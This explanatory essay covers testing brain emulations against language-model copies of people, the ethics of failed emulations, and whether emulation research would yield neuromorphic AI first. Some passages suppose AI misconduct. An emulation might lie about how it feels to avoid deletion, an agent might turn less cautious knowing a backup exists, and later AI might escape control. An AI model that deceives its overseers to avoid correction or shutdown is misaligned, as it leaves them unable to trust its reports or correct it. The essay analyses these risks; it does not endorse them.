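Suppose a woman called Ruth gives a two-hour interview about her life, and a language model receives the transcript. This copy of her fills in a personality questionnaire much as she would, as someone sociable, disorganised and inclined to worry. The testers then ask what her grandmother kept in the tin on top of the wardrobe. The copy says buttons, which is a sensible guess. Ruth's brother, asked separately, says it held their grandfather's false teeth. Ruth knew this too but didn't mention it in the interview, so the copy could match her personality perfectly and still not know it.

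Testers should ask many such questions, because the copy could answer one correctly by luck. If it had a 1 in 5 chance of guessing each answer, it would get seven or more out of ten right less than once in 1,000 attempts. Testers could try the questions on one language-model copy beforehand and discard any that it answered correctly, then use a different copy as the control.

The emulation's memory should be judged against what Ruth recalled before the scan, including her mistakes. An emulation that missed a few isolated facts might still be a good copy, since random errors in the synapses would probably destroy those memories first. An emulation could also score well despite serious damage. For example, it might answer every question about her brother correctly but not care whether it ever saw him again.

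### Preferences and traits

People don't answer questions about themselves exactly the same way twice. Testers should therefore give the person the same questionnaires and choices at least twice before the scan, then compare how much the emulation's answers differ from the person's with how much the person's own answers varied.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, applied this standard to language-model copies of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer talked to each person for about two hours, and a language model then used the transcript to answer survey questions as that person. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, cites the original study's best-known result. On questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the copies matched people's answers 85% as accurately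 as the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

This sounds close to a copy of a person, but the current version of the study, which uses a newer model, shows how much of such a score comes free. People repeated 79.5% of their own answers. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time, which is already 75% of people's own consistency. A fairer score would count only what a copy adds to this baseline:

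score = (accuracy − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3)

| Basis for the answers | Accuracy | Accuracy divided by the person's own consistency | Fairer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographic facts, such as age and race | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

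The copies built from interviews do contain information about individuals. But the interviews contained the answer to only about one question in ten, and a basis for inferring it in about four more. For the rest, the model presumably relied on general information about people. Park and colleagues found that a copy given a random fifth of the interview was still right 67.1% of the time. So most of the benefit comes from fairly little information, and longer interviews might add few of the details that only Ruth would know.

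Decisions about real money were much harder to copy. The participants played five economic games, deciding, for example, how much to share with someone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the copies based on both interviews and surveys missed people's choices by 0.29 on average, no better than predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). People's own choices two weeks later differed from their original ones by 0.21. Such games could help distinguish an emulation from a copy based on what the person said, because people's choices were fairly stable but couldn't be inferred from their descriptions of themselves.

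Personality questionnaires are less useful for this. On traits scored from 1 to 5, people differed from their own earlier scores by an average of 0.30. Guessing the sample average for everyone would be off by 0.65, only about twice as much. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports that many models predicting people's personality scores stayed close to the population average or to the model's own default guess. Their average error could be low even when they had captured little about the individual. GPT-4 did best, but the clear successes were limited to certain models and traits.

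Researchers have since built copies, which they call digital twins, from more people and more questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a dataset of 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions about their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), copies based on these answers matched the person's answers 71.7% of the time, about 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. The copies reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects tested.

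The results were worse on a wider range of new questions. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and Brucks, 2025) compared people with their copies in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share misinformation. Each copy had over 500 of the person's earlier answers. The average correlation between person and copy was 0.20, so the copies accounted for roughly 4% of the differences between people. They were only modestly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the person.

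High accuracy and a low correlation can occur together. If 80 people out of 100 say they would lend a neighbour a ladder, copies that always say yes will be right 80% of the time, but their answers won't show which 20 people would refuse. Testers should therefore choose questions to which the person consistently gives an unusual answer. If Ruth twice refused to lend the ladder, the same refusal from her emulation is better evidence of fidelity than agreement with her on a hundred questions to which nearly everyone says yes.

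The evidence on language-model copies isn't entirely consistent. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) argues that richer descriptions of a person don't make a copy faithful to that individual, while Park and colleagues find that interviews and surveys help a good deal in reproducing attitudes. Either way, a copy made without any information from the brain can score well on a questionnaire, so an emulation needs to do more than score well on one.

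Another difficulty is that the person's circumstances will have changed. Linssen and Koene expect that becoming an upload could alter someone's personality and desires even if the copy were perfect, so they suggest testing soon after the emulation first runs. Brunet conjectures that an agent may become less cautious if it knows its operators can restore an earlier version. If Ruth's emulation gambles more than she did, the cause may be a faulty reward system or the knowledge that it has a backup. Testers could distinguish these causes by hiding the backup from the emulation, but they might then be deceiving a person.

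### Learning over months

An emulation with a faulty learning rule could pass every test on its first day. To detect the fault, testers would need to know how the person learned before the scan. Ruth might spend three months learning Italian while testers recorded how fast she improved, what she forgot and which mistakes she kept making. After the scan, her emulation could spend three months learning Portuguese. Knowing Italian would help with Portuguese and skew the comparison, but the testers could measure that advantage in other people who had learned both.

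The testers would also have to repeat the earlier tests to see whether the emulation's character was drifting. Suppose its anxiety score rises by 0.05 points a month. After three months the change is 0.15, well within the 0.30 by which a person's score typically varies between tests. After a year it is 0.6, which should worry the testers. More frequent tests might reveal the trend sooner, but the emulation might remember and repeat its earlier answers.

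A change in the emulation isn't necessarily an error, since Ruth would have changed too if she had lived. But nobody can know how she would have changed in the year after her death, so testers could only check whether the emulation's changes were of a kind and size that she, or people like her, had gone through before.

A long test could also expose a language-model copy that had done well on questionnaires. Brunet notes that long-term users of AI companions often complain about failures of memory and continuity, but he knows of no published study in which people interacted with a copy for weeks or months to see when they would notice it was a copy.

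### What the emulation and its friends would say

People who knew the person could judge for themselves. Sandberg and Bostrom describe a personalised Turing test, in which people familiar with the person try to tell whether replies come from the original or the emulation. Brunet suggests a way to score this kind of test:

indiscernibility = 1 − |2 × accuracy − 1|

The score is 1 if the friends are right half the time, which is no better than guessing. It is 0.8 if they are right 60% of the time and 0 if they are always right.

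Telling these cases apart takes many conversations. Friends with an accuracy of 60% would typically be right in 12 conversations out of 20, but people who were guessing would do at least that well about a quarter of the time. In 200 conversations, guessers would be right at least 120 times in less than 1% of attempts.

After a destructive scan, the person's friends can't talk to the original. They could compare the emulation's replies with recordings, but only on questions someone had thought to ask before the scan. This makes them much weaker judges. In the experiments that Brunet reviews, people who did not ask the questions themselves did worse than chance at telling humans from machines.

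Otherwise the friends would have to talk to the emulation and decide whether it seemed like Ruth. A grieving husband may badly want it to be her, or he may find the idea so repulsive that no answer would satisfy him. Her colleagues might be calmer, but they never saw how she behaved at home. None of them could detect a change in something she kept to herself.

Testers could include the language-model copy among the candidates without telling the friends. If the friends accepted it as often as they accepted the emulation, their approval would be weak evidence that the scan had worked. The copy might well fool some of them. Brunet cites a test in which strangers judged GPT-4.5 to be human in more than 70% of conversations when it was instructed to play a particular character. Imitating someone's wife to her husband is much harder, but how well strangers spot a machine gives no reason to trust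 a husband's first impression.

The emulation's own opinion is also weak evidence, even if it is honest. To notice that it enjoys the piano less than Ruth did, it has to compare its enjoyment with its memory of hers. Suppose Ruth's brain stored the value of playing as 10 and her reward system multiplied this by 1, so her enjoyment was 10. The emulation has the same stored value, but its reward system multiplies it by 0.5, so its enjoyment is 5. If it remembers Ruth's enjoyment by running the stored value through its own reward system, it will remember that as 5 too, and will report that nothing has changed.

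People may not remember feelings in quite this way, and the emulation would have other clues. If it remembered practising the piano for two hours every evening, it might wonder why it now stopped after ten minutes. But it could explain this away, perhaps by deciding that the virtual piano was no good. Similarly, patients with the behavioural form of frontotemporal dementia often don't notice changes in themselves that alarm their families.

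An emulation might also lie. If it thought its operators would delete or alter it for failing, it would have a strong reason to say it felt fine. Linssen and Koene point out that good psychological tests can catch some faking by looking for inconsistent answers, but this wouldn't catch an emulation that believed what it said. A language-model copy might also insist that it was Ruth, so that claim can't distinguish it from an emulation.

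A wrong verdict could harm living people. Brown warns that they could hand over their agency, or neglect their health, for the sake of a digital model that isn't them. Linssen and Koene consider a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient. The tests could show that a copy had failed, but if they found no fault, the testers still could not be sure that there was none.

### The suffering of failed versions

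The tests could harm the emulations that take them. The first human emulations would probably work badly, and some might be conscious enough to suffer. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical emulation, Emma, that a company builds from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. At first her thinking is too disordered for her to have clear beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of processing, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, and she thinks coherently only after about another million. The company deletes a great many versions of her along the way.

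Copies of Ruth might go through stages similar to Emma's, although Emma isn't a copy of one person. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give an emulation like Emma at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They think it unreasonable, on current evidence, to put the chance that she has interests comparable to a human's below 1%, and they argue that even at 1% the company would need to justify how it treats her.

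Even researchers who doubted that emulations could feel anything would have a good reason to keep early runs short. Suppose they ran 300 failed versions of Ruth, each for one subjective week. If the versions were conscious, that would be nearly six years of experience. If there were a 1% chance that they were conscious, the expected amount would be about three weeks. Three million years of Emma's disordered processing would amount to an expected 30,000 years at the same 1% chance.

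Coarse emulations, such as those that model populations of neurons instead of single cells, are a less clear case. Bradley and Saad say these might arrive well before detailed ones, which is one of their reasons for considering the ethics now. They don't give a separate probability that coarse emulations would be conscious. That probability should presumably be lower than Emma's, but it might easily be above 1% for a model that could hold a conversation and ask its operators to stop.

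In a 2014 paper on the ethics of brain emulation, Sandberg proposed a simpler precaution, which is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the brain it copies and treat it accordingly. An emulated mouse would get the protections of a mouse, and a failed emulation of Ruth would get those of a patient. This rule will sometimes protect a system that feels nothing, but researchers can apply it without agreeing on a theory of consciousness.

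The theories disagree about failed emulations in particular. Mandelbaum discusses three of them in *Everything and More*. On the global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious if it is available to many other processes, such as reasoning and speech. On the higher-order theory, a mental state is conscious if the mind has a thought about that state. Both theories allow a computer to be conscious. But an emulation might have little or no experience if its parts couldn't share information or it couldn't monitor its own states. The faults that made it a bad copy could then also prevent it from suffering. Other faults, such as an overactive pain system, could leave it fully conscious and in agony.

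The third is the biological theory. If it's true, an emulation on an ordinary computer would feel nothing and so couldn't suffer. Bradley and Saad argue that such views aren't particularly popular or well supported. They add that a system might have moral interests without consciousness, for example if it has desires that others can frustrate, though it couldn't have desires if desires have to be felt.

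No measurement can currently settle whether a copy is conscious. Caitlin Lienkaemper, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that no theory of consciousness is good enough to make such a measurement trustworthy, and that a measure that worked for human brains might not work for machines. Testers would have to decide what to do with a failed copy without knowing whether it could feel.

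| View | Pausing a failed copy | Deleting it | Repairing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg's precaution | Appropriate if it seems distressed, much like sedating a patient | As serious as ending a patient's life | Like brain surgery on somebody who may be unable to consent |
| Bradley and Saad on uncertain moral status | Better than leaving it to suffer, but somebody must decide what happens to the saved copy | Needs a strong justification, even if consciousness is unlikely | Also needs one, because it may change beliefs and desires without consent |
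| Biological theory, if moral interests require consciousness | Does the copy no harm | Does the copy no harm, but may break a promise to the person | A technical matter, within the limits of what the person agreed to |

Pausing looks like the safest response to distress, since it stops any suffering and keeps the other options open, but it can also become a way to put off the decision forever. Bradley and Saad doubt that backups solve the problem of deletion, because researchers would have to choose which versions to save, and someone could still delete those later. Making the final version of Ruth very happy wouldn't compensate the earlier ones if they were separate individuals.

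Testers could avoid some of the suffering by checking the emulation under a simulated anaesthetic before waking it. They could record Ruth's brain under a general anaesthetic before the scan, then compare her emulation's activity with that recording. If the activity was badly wrong, they could correct the model before it felt anything, assuming the simulated anaesthetic worked. They could also agree beforehand on signs of distress that would make them stop a test. Linssen and Koene want clear rules on liability for defects in an emulation, and for damage from running it for a long time at too low a fidelity. An operator who might have to pay for that damage would have a reason to stop early.

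Consent is harder to arrange. Emma could not have agreed in advance to the process that created her. Ruth could leave instructions, as people do for medical care, about which faults to repair and when to delete her emulation. They would be a good guide if the emulation were too confused to express a view. But suppose it is lucid, has no interest in the piano or in her brother, and asks the engineers to leave it alone. If it is Ruth, she is entitled to change her mind. If it is somebody else, Ruth had no right to consent on its behalf. If she has survived only to some degree, her instructions may carry some weight, but it is hard to see how they could justify changing the emulation against its will.

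## Whether the work would produce brain-inspired AI first

An emulation project might never test a copy of Ruth, because its backers could find something more profitable first. To copy one person, researchers would have to learn a lot about how brains work in general. AI developers could use that knowledge to build neuromorphic AI without copying anyone.

The argument that neuromorphic AI would come first has five steps:

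1. A faithful emulation needs a detailed scan, accurate models of the brain's parts and a computer that can run them.
2. Researchers will make progress on these gradually, and some partial results will reveal useful principles, such as how the cortex learns from a few examples.
3. AI needs only some of these principles. A faithful copy needs nearly all of them, as well as everything particular to one person.
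4. Anyone who has enough principles to build a useful AI can make money by stopping there.
5. Neuromorphic AI will therefore probably arrive before a faithful emulation.

Brain-inspired AI plausibly requires less information about the brain than a copy of a person does. A learning rule that all human brains share might fit on a page, while storing even one byte for each of one person's synapses would take more than 100 terabytes. An engineer building a machine that learns would need only the rule, but copying a particular person would also require data about that person's synapses. It is less clear that partial results from emulation research would reveal useful principles, since researchers could scan every synapse and still not know how the brain learns.

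### Who makes the argument

Bostrom wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014) that a crude, distorted emulation would probably come before a faithful one, and that emulation research would probably lead to neuromorphic AI before either.

In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom calls the link between emulation research and brain-inspired AI a technology coupling, meaning that work on one technology tends to bring about the other. This worries him because he considers neuromorphic AI the least safe of three routes to advanced AI. In his view, its designers would understand it less well than AI they had built from scratch, and it would lack the compassion an emulated person might have. Someone who funded emulation because they thought it was the safest route could therefore get neuromorphic AI instead.

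Salamon, presenting her joint work with Shulman, listed three inputs to emulation: computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, which models what neurons do. Progress in any of them would also speed up brain-like AI. She thought computational neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck and that more funding could ease it, but it also looks like the most useful of the three for building neuromorphic AI. Salamon did not claim to know whether extra money would speed up emulation or AI more.

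Some opponents of emulation research think a complete emulation would be very valuable, because a trustworthy human mind running on a computer might help protect humanity from dangerous AI. But they expect that solving between 5% and 95% of the problem would do harm, because AI developers would use the partial results to build more powerful systems that nobody could control. They think a research programme is much more likely to stall in that range than to finish, so they conclude that such programmes are harmful on balance.

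The argument that modellers would fill gaps in an emulation with trained networks is a good one. Suppose a team can copy how Ruth's neurons fire but not how her synapses change over the following days, so it trains an artificial network to do that job. The emulation now learns well, but not in the way Ruth did, so it has become more capable without becoming more like her. AI developers could use the same method and would not care that the result learns differently from Ruth. A lo-fi emulation would rely on this kind of training from the start.

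The same opponents doubt that secrecy would help. An emulation project would need many specialists over many years, and some would leave and take their knowledge with them. Even the news that a method worked would help competitors.

The figures of 5% and 95% illustrate the claim and don't come from any measurement.

### Twelve problems in random order

As a toy model of the argument, suppose researchers have 12 problems to solve. Emulation and neuromorphic AI both require solving four of them, such as how synapses change with experience. Only emulation requires solving another six, such as how to scan a whole human brain without gaps and how to estimate one person's receptor levels. Only neuromorphic AI requires solving the remaining two, which are what features of the brain's learning matter and how to run them efficiently on ordinary computers.

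Researchers solve the problems one at a time in random order, so each is equally likely to be the last. If the last is one of the four shared problems, emulation and AI arrive together. If it is one of the six that only emulation needs solved, AI arrives first, and if it is one of the two that only AI needs solved, emulation does. Leaving out ties, AI comes first in 6 cases out of 8, or 75%.

In general, if emulation has *e* problems of its own and AI has *a*, the chance that AI comes first, leaving out ties, is

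*e* / (*e* + *a*)

The number of shared problems affects only how often there is a tie. With *e* fixed at six, the answer depends on how much AI needs that emulation doesn't:

| Problems that only AI needs | Chance that AI comes first, leaving out ties |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 75% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 12 | 33% |

Someone should choose a number near zero if they think AI developers could use the brain's principles almost as soon as neuroscientists found them, and a large number if they think a brain can be copied long before anyone understands it.

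In this model AI usually arrives first, but not by much. When a project needs *k* problems out of *N*, researchers solve the last of them, on average, at position *k*(*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1). AI needs six problems out of 12, so it arrives on average at position 11.1. Emulation needs ten, so it arrives at position 11.8. Both are much later than a harm that starts when researchers have solved 5% of the problem.

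But AI developers might not have to wait for a complete set, because a single principle from the brain could improve the working systems they already have. Suppose that solving any one of five of the 12 problems would give them something useful. The first of those five would be solved, on average, in position 13/6, or about 2.2, among the 12. So the claim that even early progress is dangerous depends on whether one principle is useful by itself or only in combination with the others.

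The model's least realistic assumption is that the problems are solved in random order, because hard problems tend to be solved last. Brain-inspired AI will come first more often than the model implies if the hardest problem is scanning a whole human brain, and less often if it is working out what matters in how the brain learns.

### Copying without understanding

Sandberg and Bostrom's plan is to copy a brain without understanding all of it. If that works, researchers might copy a person and still have no principles to give AI developers.

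In 2014, Katja Grace, who ran *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, compared brain emulation to stealing a technology instead of inventing it. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked store nearby, we could get better and better at picking locks and still have no nanotechnology, then one day have all of it. Grace thought emulation might arrive in a similar jump, although most technologies improve fairly smoothly.

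Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that there are many stages between copying a brain blindly and understanding it. Before a full emulation was cheap enough to replace a person, partial understanding might reduce the computing it needed, reproduce some human abilities or suggest designs for other AI. He guessed that emulation was more likely than most technologies to bring a big jump, which would happen if imaging and computing improved while understanding of the brain stayed poor. But he also thought the intermediate stages made emulation itself somewhat unlikely, and that learning from the brain might speed up AI instead. Grace answered that she would still expect a jump wherever progress depended largely on copying the brain well.

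Another member of the group pointed out that people could steal the technology from a brain with a small neocortex and wouldn't need a human one. This strengthens the case for spillover. In a survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, neuroscientists' median answers put the first mouse emulation about 60 years before the first human one. AI developers would have those decades to study a working mammalian brain that they could stop, alter and restart.

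Engineers might not need to understand a learning rule to use it, either. If modellers had measured how a synapse changes and put the rule into an emulation, an engineer could put the same rule into an artificial network and see whether the network learned anything useful. Modellers can't avoid this by leaving learning out, because an emulation whose synapses never changed couldn't form new long-term memories. It might answer a question sensibly, but it would not remain a faithful copy for long.

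However, a rule taken from the brain may not work by itself. It may depend on the wiring people are born with, on dopamine arriving at the right moment, or on sleep. If Hanson is right that nobody will understand brains well enough to redesign them, engineers may also find it hard to extract the useful parts. Biologists published the worm's wiring diagram in 1986, and mainstream AI has taken very little from it.

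Connectomics may be the part of the work least likely to produce brain-inspired AI first, because a wiring diagram contains a lot of information about one individual but rather little about how synapses change. Even some opponents of emulation research think mapping brains might do more good than harm.

### If scanning comes last

According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom points out that how much warning people had would depend on whether scanning, computing or modelling matured last. If computing were last, researchers would probably run slow or partial emulations for years, and everyone could see full emulation coming. If scanning were last, fast computers and tested models of neurons would already exist, and the first complete human scan might be running soon after technicians finished it. If modelling were last, a breakthrough could suddenly make it possible to run many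 stored scans at once.

Emulation could arrive suddenly and still come after brain-inspired AI. If scanning were the last obstacle, good models of human neurons would already exist, and AI developers might have had years to learn from them. Emulation would come first only if developers had learned nothing useful from the models in that time.

Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, also conclude that the risk probably depends on the order of the research. They suggest that scanning brains before neuroscientists fully understand them may be safer, because there would then be more emulations at the start. Presumably more people would have been scanned by the time the models worked, so no single copied person would have as much power. They call this prediction weaker than their others. It assumes that scanning can get ahead of understanding, which is possible but hardly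 certain.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two large projects give some idea of what attempts to simulate brains produce along the way. The neuroscientist Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project in Lausanne in 2005, and in 2009 he said a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2015 his team published a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex with about 31,000 neurons. A human brain has nearly three million times as many. The team worked out the connections from the shapes of sample cells and general rules about where cells connect, rather than scanning them from one rat, so the model was not a copy of any particular animal. The project ended in 2024 and left behind data, software and models for other neuroscientists.

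The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million, much of it from the European Union. It began with Markram's ambition to simulate a whole human brain. Hundreds of neuroscientists protested in 2014 that this was premature and that the project was badly run, and it later changed its leadership and aims. It produced detailed brain atlases and shared computing services for research, but it did not produce an emulation.

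It also paid for the development of two neuromorphic computers that had grown out of earlier projects. BrainScaleS, in Heidelberg, uses analogue circuits that run thousands of times faster than real neurons. SpiNNaker, in Manchester, links a million small processors that exchange signals much as neurons exchange spikes. In *Not Ready for Real Neural Nets*, a researcher on the project reported that SpiNNaker could simulate 500 million simple neurons in real time, or about one for every 170 in a human brain, but admitted that "we don't really know how to take advantage of that". Possible uses included robots and a large associative memory, of which the Hopfield network is a small example, but the large memory wasn't ready.

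So a project that set out to simulate a brain helped to produce brain-like hardware instead, much as the spillover argument predicts. But the profitable AI did not follow, and neither project yielded a method that the leading AI systems depend on. This is only modest evidence against the argument, because neither project got far towards an emulation. They lacked a complete scan of even a mouse brain, and the useful principles may come later.

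Neuromorphic chips save energy because most of their circuits do nothing until a signal arrives. But AI developers have built their methods around graphics processors, which multiply large tables of numbers quickly, and a new chip has to compete with the money and software behind them. *Safety of self-assembled neuromorphic hardware* considers devices made from networks of tiny wires. It argues that they are less likely than standard chips to produce advanced AI, because of the investment in standard chips and because the wires are difficult to manufacture. But it predicts that neuromorphic devices will be the first choice for specialised equipment that has to run on little power.

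Energy use could make brain-inspired designs more attractive. A human brain uses about 20 watts. A simplified model of one might fit on 4,500 large processors, which would use at least 4.5 megawatts if each drew a kilowatt, more than 200,000 times as much as the brain. *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* (2026) describes how the energy demands of large AI systems are reviving interest in neuromorphic computing. Nobody knows how brain-like the hardware would have to be to match the brain's efficiency and adaptability. If these depend heavily on living cells, engineers might have to combine chips with synthetic biology, and a better model of the brain on an ordinary computer would not help much.

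### What AI has already taken from the brain

The most basic idea in AI, the artificial neuron, came from neuroscience. Researchers in the 1940s and 1950s designed them as simplified versions of real neurons. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel later found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to edges at particular angles. Their work inspired the first convolutional networks, which recognise images by checking every part of a picture for the same small features.

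Other links between neuroscience and AI are weaker. In temporal-difference learning, a system learns from the gap between the reward it expected and what happened next. Richard Sutton published the method in 1988, drawing on psychologists' theories of animal learning. Neuroscientists reported in 1997 that dopamine neurons seem to signal a similar gap, so the AI method helped explain the brain. Backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each connection in a network, comes from calculus. Engineers developed the transformer, the design behind large language models, to translate text.

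None of these methods came from a connectome or an emulation. Hubel and Wiesel recorded from one cell at a time with electrodes, and the useful result was a simple idea that others could describe in a few sentences. AI developers may therefore learn more from small, clever experiments than from an enormous scan.

The philosopher and neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith was more hopeful about detailed brain research. In *On the Eve of Artificial Minds*, written in the mid-2010s, he expected brain-like methods to succeed where classical AI had failed, and he pointed to the rapid growth of neuromorphic hardware. He was right that networks of artificial neurons would do better than classical AI, but their success has come much more from data and graphics processors than from new discoveries about the brain.

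Little has passed from neuroscience into AI, perhaps because the brain's principles are hard to extract or because neuroscientists haven't yet found the valuable ones. Opponents of emulation research prefer the second explanation, which is reasonable, since AI developers can't use principles that nobody has found. But it also means that there are hardly any past examples of the danger they describe.

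A rough calculation suggests that one emulation programme would make little difference to when AI arrives. If neuroscience accounts for 3% of progress in AI, and a $100 million programme would add 7% to a year's relevant neuroscience, the programme would bring AI forward by 0.03 × 0.07 of a year, or about 18 hours. The estimate rises if neuroscientists might make a major discovery. A 20% chance each decade of a discovery that saves AI developers five years would save them an average of one year per decade. Neuroscience would then contribute 10% instead of 3%, and the programme would bring AI forward by about two and a half days.

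All of these inputs are guesses. The calculation also treats emulation research as no more useful to AI than other neuroscience, although emulation research might focus on the learning mechanisms that AI lacks. If it were 20 times as useful for the same money, the 18 hours would become about 15 days. The programme could matter much more if its success persuaded AI companies to spend billions of dollars on the same approach.

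### Ordinary AI may come before both

The leading AI systems in late 2026 are artificial neural networks that learned from text, images, computer code and trial and error. None was derived from a brain scan, and they are brain-inspired only in the loose sense that their units began as simplified models of neurons. So ordinary AI may well reach human level before either neuromorphic AI or a faithful emulation arrives.

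Few leading AI researchers expected emulation to produce human-level AI before other approaches. In the early 2010s, Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked several groups which research approaches might contribute most to human-level AI. No respondent from a list of the 100 most cited AI authors chose whole brain emulation, compared with 46% of respondents from conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities about as broad as a person's.

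This weakens the spillover argument as a warning. If ordinary AI would reach the same abilities anyway, principles from the brain might only bring them forward a little. Those principles could still help with things brains do well, such as learning from few examples or using little energy. At least one well-funded company, Flourish, is collecting brain data, hoping to find a core algorithm it can use in AI. It doesn't need to preserve anyone's personality, so it fits the claim that stopping before a full emulation can be profitable.

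The warning is weak, but that doesn't make emulation more likely to come first. An AI company that already has a profitable product has even less reason to spend decades copying a person.

### Emulation as a route to safer AI

If emulation did come first, it might make later AI safer. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports that most participants in an informal poll at a 2009 workshop thought so. The attendees were not a random sample, but she also gives three reasons for this view.

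Psychologists already know a good deal about humans. Before the technology was ready, people could decide whom to copy and design institutions that gave the copies good reasons to behave well. Emulations could also run quickly and in many copies, which would make it easier for them to monitor less human AI systems. They could do more thinking for each unit of computing power, so they might work out the theory of a safe AI instead of relying on enormous computers.

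Salamon's talk gives the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States got four years before its nearest rival. If a country had a similar lead in emulation and ran its emulated researchers at 1,000 times human speed, the researchers would have 4,000 subjective years to work on safety.

Emulations would not be a permanent solution. Salamon expects emulated researchers to design AGI faster than human ones could, so the world would go through one dangerous change when emulations arrived and probably another when they built something more powerful. The first change might make the second safer, but the total risk includes both.

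Eckersley and Sandberg also think emulation would be safer if it came sooner, but their reason is that slower computers would make its effects more gradual and give society time to adjust. This conflicts with Salamon's hope, because slow computers would not give emulated researchers thousands of years to think. Eckersley and Sandberg also stress computer security. If computing time is easy to steal, a thief might run stolen emulations or create an army of copies, and emulation could upset the balance of power between countries. They think it would be safer to develop emulation openly if owners can protect their computers.

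The speed itself may be unachievable. To run at 1,000 times human speed, a detailed model that updates its neurons 10,000 times per simulated second has to complete an update every 100 nanoseconds. Light travels only 30 metres in that time, and thousands of processors would have to exchange signals between updates. Feng's human-scale simulation would have taken five days to simulate an hour of thought.

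Emulated researchers would also be expensive. If each of the 4,500 to 9,000 processors needed to store a simplified human brain cost $5 an hour to rent, and the model ran in real time, one emulated person would cost $22,500 to $45,000 an hour. A human specialist might charge $200 an hour. Even if the emulation ran at five times human speed, the work a specialist does in an hour would cost more than 20 times as much. Long-term learning could roughly double the memory needed for each synapse and raise the price further.

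Cheaper computers will benefit ordinary AI as well as emulations. The processors that ran one emulated researcher could run hundreds of copies of a large AI model. Modellers may find ways to simplify a brain without changing the person much, but a faithful emulation has to keep the brain's inefficiencies, whereas developers can redesign an AI model for efficiency. It therefore seems unlikely that anyone would use emulations for ordinary mental work if AI could do it. Emulations would be worth paying for only where it mattered that the worker was human, or a particular human.

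Trust might be such a case. An emulation of a kind and sensible woman would start with human values, which no AI does automatically. But a small error in copying her dopamine system could change what she wants without changing how she talks, and nobody knows how even a perfect copy would behave after waking up inside a computer and having enormous power. Developers can also test an AI system far more than most people would consider acceptable for her.

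A more modest proposal is to study an emulation as a working example of human values and use the results to train AI. This would need only a few emulations, so the price would matter less. However, researchers can already interview living people, and language models have learned a lot about human values from human writing. An emulation might still be useful for finding out what somebody would think after a century of reflection, but that simulation would take the longest to run and its result would be the hardest to check.

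These uses also depend on emulation arriving in time. If AI keeps improving at its present rate, the important decisions may be made before the first human emulation exists. Emulation would have its best chance if governments agreed to stop developing more powerful AI and the agreement held for long enough. If the agreement had a 1 in 12 chance of collapsing each month and emulation were 12 months away, the chance of it lasting long enough would be (11/12)¹², or about 35%. If earlier research had saved a month, it would be (11/12)¹¹, or about 38%. The extra three percentage points could be worth a lot of money if emulation greatly improved safety, but only in a world with such an agreement.

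### AI could speed up emulation

Better AI could in turn help brain emulation by correcting tracing software's mistakes, choosing more informative experiments and finding simpler models of how synapses change. Salamon mentions that people might use a partly controlled AGI to create emulations, which could then help build a more sophisticated AGI safely.

Physical work would limit how fast this could go. Technicians or robots would still have to fix, label and image about 1.2 million cubic millimetres of tissue, which might take about 16,000 fast microscopes running for a year. Nerve cells grown in a laboratory need one to three months to mature before anyone can experiment on them. A careful team would also emulate a mouse and watch the emulation learn for a while before destroying a human brain. Even if AI did all the thinking instantly and every step worked the first time, the work would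 probably take many months.

AI might also reduce the demand for emulation. To make a faithful copy of Ruth, a company would need her preserved brain, thousands of microscopes and a building full of processors. Another company could interview her for two hours and sell her family a language model that imitated her speech, ready the same afternoon. The model would lack her memory of what her grandmother kept in the tin, but some families might decide that it was close enough.
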